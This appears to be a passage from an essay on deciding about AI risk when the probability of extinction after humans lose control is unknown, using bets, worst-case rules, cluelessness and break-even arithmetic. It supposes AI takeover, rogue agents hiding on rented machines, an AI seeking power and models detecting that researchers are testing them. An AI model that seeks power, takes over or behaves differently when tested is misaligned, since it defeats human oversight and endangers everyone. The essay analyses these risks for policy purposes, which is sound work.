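Betting with a range of probabilities can also be less profitable than betting with a single number. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes computer simulations in which players bet on coins of unknown bias. In each of a thousand rounds, a player sees four more tosses, then bets on heads, bets on tails or doesn't bet. A player who starts with a single probability distribution, treating every possible bias as equally likely, has done better than the players tested so far who use ranges. However, these players learn from thousands of tosses of the same coin, whereas people who lost control of an AI would have no earlier cases to learn from.

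### Choosing by the worst case

One popular rule for people with a range of probabilities is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. With a range of 10% to 80%, the lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. Refusing a bet is worth zero, so you refuse either one alone. If someone offers you both as a package, the lowest expected value is +$5, so you accept.

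Nate Soares, in *Knightian uncertainty*, argues against this rule, which an acquaintance he calls Sir Percy had defended to him. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that people supposedly can't measure, named after the economist Frank Knight. Sir Percy treats it differently from the ordinary uncertainty of a fair die. Soares replies that the rule isn't even cautious, and gives an example with two boxes. You don't know which box is in front of you, and you have to choose drawer A or drawer B:

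| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (worth $3 on average) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (worth $5 on average) | Win $10 |

Most people would take drawer B, which is certain to pay a few dollars. Sir Percy assumes the worst about which box he faces, but he is willing to gamble at the stated odds inside the drawers. Drawer A's worst-case expected value is $3 and drawer B's is $2, so he chooses A and almost always loses $1,000.

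The example depends partly on assuming that each dollar is worth the same to Sir Percy. If he hated losing $1,000, he could take that into account and choose drawer B. But this supports Soares' main point, that caution should come from how much you mind each outcome and not from a special rule about probabilities. Soares would rather have a certain $100 than roll a thousand-sided die that loses him $898 on a 1 and pays him $101 otherwise. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, but losing $898 would hurt him more than the extra dollar would help.

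His other main objection applies directly to the sceptic. Suppose a tennis match is over and you don't know whether Anabel won. You might say that the right credence is either 0 or 1, but you don't know which. If you follow the worst-case rule, you will refuse to bet on either Anabel or her opponent, even at a billion to one. You turn down a huge gain because, for each bet, the worst case is that you are certain to lose.

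Someone whose range for P(E|L) runs from 0 to 1 is in the same position. If he follows the rule, he will treat extinction as certain once humans lose control, because that is the worst case. He will give up as much to prevent loss of control as the most confident pessimist, even though he began by saying nobody could know anything about the outcome. If the world without advanced AI also had an entirely unknown chance of ending, perhaps through a plague that AI could have stopped, both options would have the same worst case and the rule wouldn't help him choose.

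Soares admits that the rule can be a useful habit for people, who tend to be overconfident and often forget to consider what could go wrong. His own remedy is to include the badness of extinction in the stakes, but he still has to estimate how likely extinction is.

### When the seller knows more

People often avoid unknown odds in experiments. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no exact probabilities fit both preferences.

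One explanation is that people give blue a range of probabilities, from 0 to 2/3, and dislike such ranges. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people suspect a trick. If the person who fills the urn also pays out on your bet, he can leave out the blue marbles when you bet on blue and put in as many as possible when you bet on "not blue". In both cases you are safer with the bet whose odds he can't change.

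Ben Kuhn's *Probability, uncertainty, and markets* defends refusing to name a price for a similar reason. Someone who asks for your probability that aliens exist has probably thought about it more than you have. If you offered to buy and sell tickets at the same price, they could choose whichever side was better for them, a problem economists call adverse selection.

A gap between someone's buying and selling prices doesn't prove that their probability is imprecise. Suppose you think a claim is exactly 50% likely, and you buy and sell tickets that pay £1 if it is true. Half of the people who might trade with you already know whether it is true. The others are guessing and will trade at any price you name. If you buy and sell at 50p, you break even on average against the guessers and lose 50p on every trade with someone who knows. To break even overall, you have to buy at 25p and sell at 75p,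 so that you gain 25p on average from each guesser and lose 25p to each person who knows. Your prices are then 50p apart, although your credence is exactly 0.5.

Kuhn distinguishes between the probability in your head and one you are willing to act on with other people. Another reason he gives for keeping quiet is that you may expect to change your mind if you think for longer, and naming a number now could make you reluctant to change it. Both are good reasons not to answer a question or take a bet, but they don't help when you have to decide anyway. Soares agrees that strangers who offer bets often know something you don't, but says that when you face an ordinary decision "inaction is a choice".

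Decisions about AI are a mixture of the two. No bookmaker sets P(E|L) to cheat forecasters, but a company that asks the public to accept the risks of its new system knows more about the system than the public does, and gains if people agree. An AI that asked for more power would be an even better-informed seller, since it might know what it intended to do with that power. In both cases the request is evidence, and people have a reason to demand better odds than their initial credence suggests. If people can investigate the system before they decide, the best response to an offer at unknown odds may be to delay, though delaying is also a choice with its own risks.

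### Where building an AI differs from buying a ticket

A person who doesn't buy the horse ticket keeps his 30p. With AI, it isn't obvious which choice corresponds to keeping your money. Building a powerful system could be seen as the bet, with everyone's lives as the stake and the system's benefits as the prize. Holding back could also be seen as the bet, because people would then give up those benefits as a kind of insurance premium.

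For someone with an exact credence, the description doesn't matter. Let *b* be the value of the system if all goes well, *d* the harm if it causes a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of the catastrophe. Building has the higher expected value if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pd*, which means that *p* must be below

*b* / (*b* + *d*)

If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, the break-even probability is 1%, whichever choice you call the bet.

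If someone has a range of probabilities instead of a single number, how the choice is described can determine what she does. Suppose her range for *p* is 0.1% to 30%, and she accepts a bet only if it looks favourable across the whole range. She won't build if she treats building as the bet, but she will build if she treats paying the insurance premium as the bet, because she refuses that instead. She knows the same things in both cases, so she needs a separate reason for treating one choice as the default before she uses this rule. "Do nothing unusual" doesn't identify the default if other companies are already building, or if life without the system is also seriously dangerous.

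A company may be unable to decline the bet. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if anyone builds the system, and there is a 90% chance that a rival will build it if this company doesn't. Holding back then reduces the risk only from 10% to 9%. If the rival is more careless and would create a 12% risk, holding back raises the risk to 10.8%. The company can then claim that it makes the world safer by building.

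That claim depends heavily on the 90%, which, unlike the odds on a die, can change with what the companies do. If each of five companies would stop when the other four did, their forecasts that somebody will build the system come true only because all five act on them. A law or an agreement they could verify would change the probability as well as the choice. A few companies accept or decline the bet on behalf of everyone else, whose lives are part of the stake.

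The other large difference is that losing could end all future bets. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of doubling your stake and a 10% chance of losing it. Staking everything multiplies your money by 1.8 on average. If you do it twenty times in a row, you will have about 127,000 times your original money on average, but you have a more than even chance of being ruined by the seventh bet and an 88% chance of being ruined by the twentieth. The average comes entirely from the 12% of cases in which you win every time and turn each pound into about £1 million.

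If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving fifty generations would be about 60%. A risk that seemed worth taking once might not be worth taking every time a company trained a new model. You can still use expected values if you count everything you would lose, including the chance to make later choices.

### Bets that people have made on doom

Nobody could collect on an ordinary bet on extinction, and a bet on survival may not reveal how likely you think extinction is. Suppose a ticket pays £100 in 2030 if humanity survives, and a savings bond pays £100 in 2030 either way. The bond is also useless to you if everyone is dead, so the two are worth the same to you whether you think extinction is 1% or 99% likely. To reveal your probability, the bet has to compare money you can spend now with money you would pay or receive later. The optimist therefore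 has to pay the pessimist now, and the pessimist pays back more later if humanity survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI unaligned with human aims has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface, even if AIs have taken all power.

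In 2024 Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a larger bet. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns for a pause in AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation. Colbourn had put the chance of doom at about 90% if someone builds human-level AI, which he expected within five years. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

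In both bets the pessimist receives a sum and owes twice as much later. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the probability of not having to repay is 50%. But money now is usually worth more than the same amount later, even if nobody expects the world to end. If its value falls at a rate *r* a year after inflation, and the bet lasts *T* years, the break-even probability is

1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / 2

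This is the probability of doom above which the pessimist gains on average, and below which the optimist does, provided that the pessimist always pays his debt:

| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the bet | About 13 years | About 3 years and 8 months |
| Break-even with no interest | 50% | 50% |
| Break-even at 2% a year | 35% | 46% |
| Break-even at 5% a year | 6% | 40% |
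| Rate at which the break-even is zero | About 5.5% | About 21% |

Caplan described his bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 over the 13 years by investing it instead. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The only point he could see in it was to let two well-known people state their predictions publicly.

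By Sumner's comparison, a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% after inflation should do that instead of betting, however likely he thinks extinction is, because he wouldn't have to repay the bank after extinction either. Critics made the same objection to Colbourn's bet, where it was stronger because he was in effect paying about 21% a year. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was small and irregular, and that he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. He also thought money would help PauseAI much more in 2024 than at the end of 2027, and hoped his investments would more than double in the meantime. Someone with those reasons could accept the bet even if he thought the chance of extinction was far below 50%.

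Yudkowsky joked that he made the bet to use Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world. He himself had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol and the other on Donald Trump's election. He warned readers that his bet with Caplan didn't necessarily express a firm view about 2030.

The optimist takes a different risk, that the pessimist won't pay. Grilo calculated that he needed at least a 60% chance of repayment to do better than investing the money at 5%, and he estimated the chance at about 90%. The pessimist could reassure the optimist by locking away the money he might owe, but that would leave him less to spend before the end of the world, and he took the bet to have more. Colbourn looked into using his house as security and heard that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced.

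Neither bet has fallen due, and we won't learn much about P(E|L) from them when they do. Both are about whether people survive until a certain date, so the optimist wins if nobody ever loses control of an AI. A reader of Caplan's post describes a bet that depends more directly on P(E|L). He says he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a misaligned superintelligence and it doesn't destroy the world. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for Yudkowsky if the chance of both things happening is below 1%. If he thought a misaligned superintelligence was 50% likely, he would have to put the chance of surviving it below 2%. If he thought it was only 5% likely, he could put the chance of survival as high as 20%.

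In a better bet on P(E|L), the optimist would pay first as before, and the pessimist would return the money with interest if people never lost control of the AI, or pay back a larger sum if they lost control and survived. But after a takeover there might be no banks or courts, and the survivors might own nothing. An optimist who was sure an AI would spare humanity could still refuse this bet because he doubted the AI would let anyone collect a debt.

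## Deciding when the outcome after loss of control is unknown

We can learn little from bets about P(E|L), the probability of extinction given loss of control, but many decisions don't require knowing it exactly. Even if the sceptic is right that it has no meaningful value, we can compare the options at every value from 0 to 1. The choice is easy if one option is better throughout that range, and simple arithmetic shows which choices depend on the value.

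In the formulas, *q* is P(E|L) and *r* is the probability of extinction without loss of control. The numbers in the calculations are illustrations, not measurements.

### What forecasts made before the threshold can settle

In the opening example, P(L) was 0.20 and *r* was 0.01, so the total risk of extinction was between 0.8% and 20.8%. Someone who accepts those two inputs but claims to know nothing about *q* can still rule out a total of 50%. The upper limit depends only on forecasts about the time before the threshold, when people can still test the systems and watch how companies and governments handle them.

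If better safeguards halved P(L) to 0.10, the range would become 0.9% to 10.9%. The top would fall by nearly ten percentage points, while the bottom would rise by a tenth of a point because people who keep control of AI still face plagues and wars. The sceptic, without any view about what an uncontrolled AI would do, can therefore see that safeguards greatly lower the worst case.

The same reasoning can turn an estimate of extinction risk into a minimum for P(L). Lohn cites a study in which worried forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and doubters put it at 0.1%. If AI can cause extinction only through loss of control, P(L) must be at least 25% by the worried forecasters' estimate and at least 0.1% by the doubters', since *q* can't be more than 1.

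### When a preventive measure is worth its cost

Imagine a measure, perhaps a strict licensing scheme, that cuts P(L) by 0.05, from 0.20 to 0.15. Count extinction as a loss of 1 and put the cost of the measure, *c*, on the same scale. A cost of 0.005 then means that the measure is as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction. The measure replaces a 5% chance of facing risk *q* with a 5% chance of facing risk *r*, so it pays if 0.05(*q* − *r*) is greater than *c*. In other words, it pays if

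*q* > *r* + *c*/0.05

A measure with a downside of 0.005 is worth taking if *q* is above 0.11, while one with a downside of 0.02 is worth taking only if *q* is above 0.41.

Now compare someone who puts *q* at 0.25 with someone who puts it at 0.90:

| | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk avoided | 0.012 | 0.0445 |
| Net gain from the cheap measure | +0.007 | +0.0395 |
| Net gain from the dear measure | −0.008 | +0.0245 |

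They disagree enormously about what follows loss of control, but both should buy the cheap measure. Their disagreement matters only for the dear one.

The complete sceptic can't join them, because he doesn't know whether *q* is above 0.11. If *q* were 0, even a free measure would do slight harm, since it would replace no risk of extinction with a 1% risk. That odd result comes from counting every outcome with survivors as a success, even if the survivors have no power over their own lives.

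### Counting the loss of power as well

Let *d* be the loss if people survive but are disempowered, on the scale where extinction is 1. If every loss of control ends in either extinction or disempowerment, the test becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*d* − *r* > *c*/0.05

With *d* at 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.49 even if *q* is 0. The dear measure needs only 0.40, so it pays for every value of *q*. The table gives the value that *q* must exceed for measures of different cost, including one that is twice as expensive as the dear one:

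| Cost of the measure | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.11 | Pays for every *q* | Pays for every *q* |
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.26 | Pays for every *q* |
| 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Greenblatt made much the same point in his Redwood Research essay on deaths after a takeover. He thinks that raising the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change what people do very much, at least on typical views of what matters. Even if nobody died, people would be disempowered and the long-run future would probably be much worse. The table supports his view for measures that are undemanding or moderately demanding. For the most demanding measure, someone at 0.25 and someone at 0.90 would disagree even if *d* were 0.5.

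How bad disempowerment is depends on what you care about. If you mainly want people to shape the next billion years, losing that power forever may be almost as bad as extinction, so *d* is close to 1 and *q* hardly matters. If you mainly care about people now alive and expect an AI to feed and house them well, you might put *d* at 0.1. Greenblatt also mentions outcomes worse for people than death. In those cases *d* is above 1, and a higher chance of extinction would make loss of control less bad.

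The formula leaves out losses of control that would end in neither extinction nor disempowerment, like the agent that hides on rented machines and is merely a nuisance. If only half of all losses of control led to takeover and the rest did no lasting harm, the expensive measure, with *d* at 0.5, would be worth taking only if extinction after a takeover was more than 64% likely. Greenblatt's remark is about takeover, and it is much less convincing for loss of control in general.

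People could also keep control of AI and still lose their freedom. Alexander gives a 30% chance of some other permanent setback, such as a dictatorship. If that setback also counted as a loss of 0.5, avoiding loss of control would still leave an expected loss of about 0.16, and the expensive measure would be worth taking only if *q* were above about 0.12.

### Choices that depend on the aftermath

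Some people want to improve what happens after a takeover as well as prevent one. Greenblatt suggests that measures which don't stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths along the way. Failed attempts might kill many people, for instance by causing a pandemic. Researchers could also try to make AIs more willing to spare people.

The share of a budget that should go to work on the aftermath depends on *q*. If the same money would otherwise cut P(L) by one percentage point, work on the aftermath avoids more extinction risk only if it reduces *q* by more than 1.2 percentage points from a starting value of 0.25, or by more than about 4.5 points from 0.90. If *d* is 0.5, these thresholds rise to about 6 and 9 points, because someone who survives under an AI's rule has still lost half of what there was to lose.

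Training AIs to care about people could also backfire by leaving them with strange preferences about people. Greenblatt thinks such preferences are one reason a takeover could kill everyone. Weighing that danger requires some forecast of how an AI would act on them once it had power.

A forecast beyond the threshold also matters when a choice makes one kind of loss of control more likely and another less likely. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI, which cares much more about this month than the next, is generally less likely to take over and more likely to accept a deal with people. But if it did take over, even a month's delay to save people would be expensive from its point of view. Suppose a developer could choose which kind to build:

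| | Impatient AI | Patient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of loss of control | 15% | 20% |
| Probability of extinction if that happens | 60% | 30% |
| Total probability of extinction | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Expected loss if *d* is 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.138 |

The patient AI is less likely to cause extinction, even though people are more likely to lose control of it. If the developer counts disempowerment as half as bad as extinction, the impatient AI becomes slightly better. The developer can't choose between them using P(L) alone, so a sceptic who won't compare the two probabilities of extinction has no basis for choosing.

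Decisions about how widely to spread AI raise the same problem. Greenblatt thinks that if there are many rogue AIs, at least one is more likely to gain from killing huge numbers of people. A policy that spread powerful models more widely could therefore change *q* as well as P(L).

The aftermath matters most directly when people decide whether to build advanced AI at all. Suppose that building it creates the whole 20% chance of losing control, and that its benefits, averaged over all outcomes, are as good as removing a 10% chance of extinction. If only extinction counts as a loss, holding back is better when 0.20(*q* − 0.01) exceeds 0.1, or when *q* exceeds 0.51. Someone who puts *q* at 0.25 should therefore go ahead, while someone who puts it at 0.90 should not. If *d* is 0.5, the break-even probability falls to 0.02, so holding back is better for almost any *q*.

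### When the other numbers are in dispute

These calculations take P(L) and the effect of the measure as given, and people disagree about both. AI as Normal Technology points out that, in the large forecasting tournament, the probability of extinction from AI given by AI experts at the 75th percentile was at least 100 times as high as that given by superforecasters at the 25th. If loss of control is the only route to extinction from AI and the two groups agreed on P(L), the superforecasters would have to put *q* at 1% or less. It seems more likely that much of their disagreement is about P(L).

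A disagreement about P(L) can affect a decision more than one about *q*. The measure above removes a quarter of the risk of losing control. If P(L) is 1%, the measure reduces it by 0.25 percentage points, and even the cheap version would be worth buying only if *q* were above 2.01, which is impossible. If P(L) is 50%, the measure reduces it by 12.5 percentage points, and even the expensive version is worth buying when *q* is above 0.17. The sceptic is right that refining an estimate of the aftermath isn't enough to work out what to spend.

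A measure might even raise P(L). Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that it is uncertain whether an AI policy will help or harm, and by how much. Limiting who can build powerful AI might help people contain a superintelligence, but it could also concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure would be disastrous. They add that nobody can reliably measure the benefits that restrictions would prevent, and that it is unclear how to quantify a loss of freedom.

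If a measure had a 60% chance of cutting P(L) by 0.05 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the average cut would be only 0.01. With *d* at 0, the cheap version would then be worthwhile only if *q* were above 0.51, and the expensive version never would be. An EA Forum essay, *A note against the maximality rule*, gives the example of someone who puts the probability that a pause in AI would reduce existential risk anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. If a pause changed P(L) by 0.05, up or down, its average effect could be anything from raising P(L) by 0.005 to cutting it by 0.015. This person couldn't decide about the pause even if she knew the exact value of *q*.

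This is a strong objection to a confident calculation, but it applies to some measures more than others. A pause could help a careless rival, but it is harder to see how a duty to report accidents would make loss of control much more likely.

### Whether long-run effects leave people clueless

A person who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live has to consider effects far beyond the next few decades. She might conclude that she has no idea which option is better, even if she is fairly sure that one makes extinction less likely. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this worry from a serious one.

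In her harmless case, you stop to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of you and then other people, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which child they have. One of those children might have a descendant who becomes a dictator. Such effects won't actually cancel out. If you add up 10,000 effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will typically be dozens away from zero, and it tends to move further away as you add more. But for every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The effects therefore cancel in expected value, so you can help the old lady without worrying about them.

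Greaves thinks the serious form, complex cluelessness, arises when you have reasons to expect better long-run effects from one option, different reasons to expect better ones from the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that protects children from malaria with insecticide-treated nets. Saving children may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments on one side don't match those on the other, so you can't assume they cancel out.

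Slowing AI down looks like a complex case, because it might give safety researchers time to find mistakes or might let a less careful country take the lead. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in such a case would have a range of probabilities. But she allows that the person may have to settle on exact probabilities and maximise expected value as usual, and then only the person's discomfort would need explaining.

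In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers how people should choose if they do use ranges of probabilities. He uses the maximality rule, under which you should prefer option A to option B only if A has the higher expected value for every probability in your range. He argues that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer a charity that distributes mosquito nets, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, to one that spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Even a minute change in the risk of extinction could outweigh the lives saved, and nobody knows whether either donation would raise or lower that risk. Mogensen also doubts that the rule would oblige anyone to work on the risk of extinction from AI, because there is so little evidence that such work succeeds.

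Under this rule, a sceptic who counts only extinction may either buy the expensive measure or do nothing, because the measure produces a net gain if *q* is 1 and a net loss if *q* is 0. But if the cheap measure reduces P(L) by the same amount, it is better for every *q*, and the rule excludes buying the expensive one.

Mogensen admits that the rule can permit an option that is never the best. Suppose a bold plan has a net value of 0.05*q* − 0.02, and a half-hearted one has a net value of 0.019*q* − 0.009. Doing nothing is best if *q* is below 0.4, and the bold plan is best if *q* is above 0.4. The rule still permits the half-hearted plan, because it is better than the bold plan when *q* is 0 and better than doing nothing when *q* is 1. Governments that can't agree often choose something in the middle, so they have reason to check that the compromise would be the best choice on at least one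 person's view.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness*, a summary of his longer series of essays, that impartial concern for all consequences everywhere gives you no justification for preferring any action to any other. His reason is that people understand the possible futures too vaguely to judge how good they would be, and have never thought of many of them.

DiGiovanni answers the point that people have to choose anyway by saying that being forced to pick A or B doesn't give you an impartial reason to pick A. He also rejects the assumption that the effects nobody has thought of will cancel out in expectation, because discovering just one of them would change what you expect of the others. Both replies are good. The sceptic does need some way to decide, but being forced to choose doesn't show that expected value over the entire future is the right way.

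Other philosophers find the conclusion so implausible that they would rather reject one of its premises. DiGiovanni attributes this objection to Chappell and Mogensen, among others. He replies that you can't directly see which action has better consequences, the way you can see that a wall is white, because you have to add up the consequences first.

He says that even if he is right, other reasons for acting remain, such as compassion and honesty. A government responsible for its living citizens can count only their deaths and their loss of freedom. The break-even calculations then still apply, but anyone who uses them has to say whose interests they include.

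The philosopher Simon Friederich, replying to Greaves, uses a distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. A cause is sensitive if a small change in the circumstances would have prevented its effect. One bed net is an extremely sensitive cause of whatever influence it has on politics in the 22nd century. But if every human dies, nobody will be born afterwards, and different weather or a different election result wouldn't change that. This makes some long-run effects of extinction unusually easy to predict, but it doesn't make it easy to predict whether the AIs left behind would do anything valuable.

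DiGiovanni also suggests research that could help forecasters directly. In some fields, people have often discovered new considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. Researchers could test which forecasting methods still work reasonably well in those fields before using any of them to predict what the world would be like after superintelligence.

### Precaution, robust policies and waiting

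Expected value is most useful when people roughly agree about the inputs, or when they disagree but end up on the same side of the break-even probability. It also gives an estimate of how much a measure is worth, which a government with a limited budget needs to know. The results depend heavily on how bad you consider extinction to be. If you count only the eight billion people alive now, a loss of 0.02 is as bad as 160 million deaths. If you also count future people and treat extinction as a thousand times worse, the loss from the same measure is only 0.00002 on the new scale, and the break-even value of *q* falls from 0.41 to 0.0104.

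Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. They are right to be suspicious of arguments in which the size of the stakes settles the question and the evidence hardly matters. But at a *q* of 0.25, the cheap measure is worth buying even if you count only people alive today and leave out the astronomical numbers who might live in the future.

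Precaution is easiest to justify when only one of the two possible mistakes is permanent. People who delay a safe system can still build it next year, but they can't take back one that crosses the threshold. Delay also does some permanent harm, since people will die who would have lived if AI had found a cure in time. The case for precaution is therefore strongest for short delays and for measures that still let people use most of the technology.

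Narayanan and Kapoor think precaution suits AI badly because a system's risks are hard to establish before people use it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This is good advice for a lapse. A hospital that can run without its software will cope better with an attack by a rogue agent, and engineers who can isolate a network quickly may stop the agent from spreading. But these preparations have to work before the threshold, because afterwards people might survive but wouldn't have the power to repair what had gone wrong.

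Robust policies work reasonably well whichever forecast is right. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls several of them "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report harmful incidents. People can adopt these policies without agreeing on *q* or P(L), since even someone who thinks loss of control is almost impossible can want to know when AI systems fail.

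But a policy that everyone can accept may not reduce the risk much. If all the no-regret policies together cut P(L) from 20% to 18%, someone who puts *q* at 0.90 would still estimate the chance of extinction at about 16%. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend cautiously promoting some policies that would help if AI develops like other technologies, such as releasing models openly. They accept that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control. Robustness can't settle whether to promote such policies, because either choice would be a serious mistake on one of the two views.

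One common method for such cases is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what you get and what the best option would have given you. If only extinction counts and *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, buying the expensive measure could cause a regret of up to 0.0205, and not buying it could cause one of up to 0.0295, so this method favours buying. It would do so at any cost below 0.0245, which is also the highest cost worth paying if *q* is 0.5. For a choice like this, then, a sceptic who minimises regret decides as if *q* were at the midpoint of its range, although he has no better reason for that number than before.

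Waiting for more information makes the most sense when it will arrive soon and nothing important will change in the meantime. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment hold for real AI systems.

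The value of waiting for research depends on whether the result could change the decision. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.90, and only extinction counts. The cheap measure is worth buying at either value, so research into *q* is worthless for that decision. Buying the expensive measure now has an average gain of 0.00825. If researchers could first find out which value was right, people would buy it only if *q* was 0.90, and the average gain would be 0.01225. Finding out is therefore worth 0.004, as much as removing a 0.4% chance of extinction. The advantage of waiting disappears if the delay makes the measure more than about 18% less effective.

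The research also has to be reliable enough to change the decision. If a study that gives the right answer 75% of the time finds that *q* is 0.25, there is still a 25% chance that *q* is 0.90, so the average value of *q* is 0.4125. This is just above the break-even probability of 0.41, so people should buy the expensive measure whatever the study finds. Experiments on whether models will give up resources to protect people might easily be less reliable than that, since the models may know that researchers are testing them.

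People also use "waiting" for opposite policies: a company delaying the release of a system until it knows more, or a government delaying regulation of the company until it knows more. If the company waits, people have time to learn before anyone reaches the threshold. If only the government waits, the evidence may arrive too late to use. A sceptic whose range for *q* runs from 0 to 1 can't expect to narrow it in either case, but he can still learn more about P(L) and the drawbacks of each measure.
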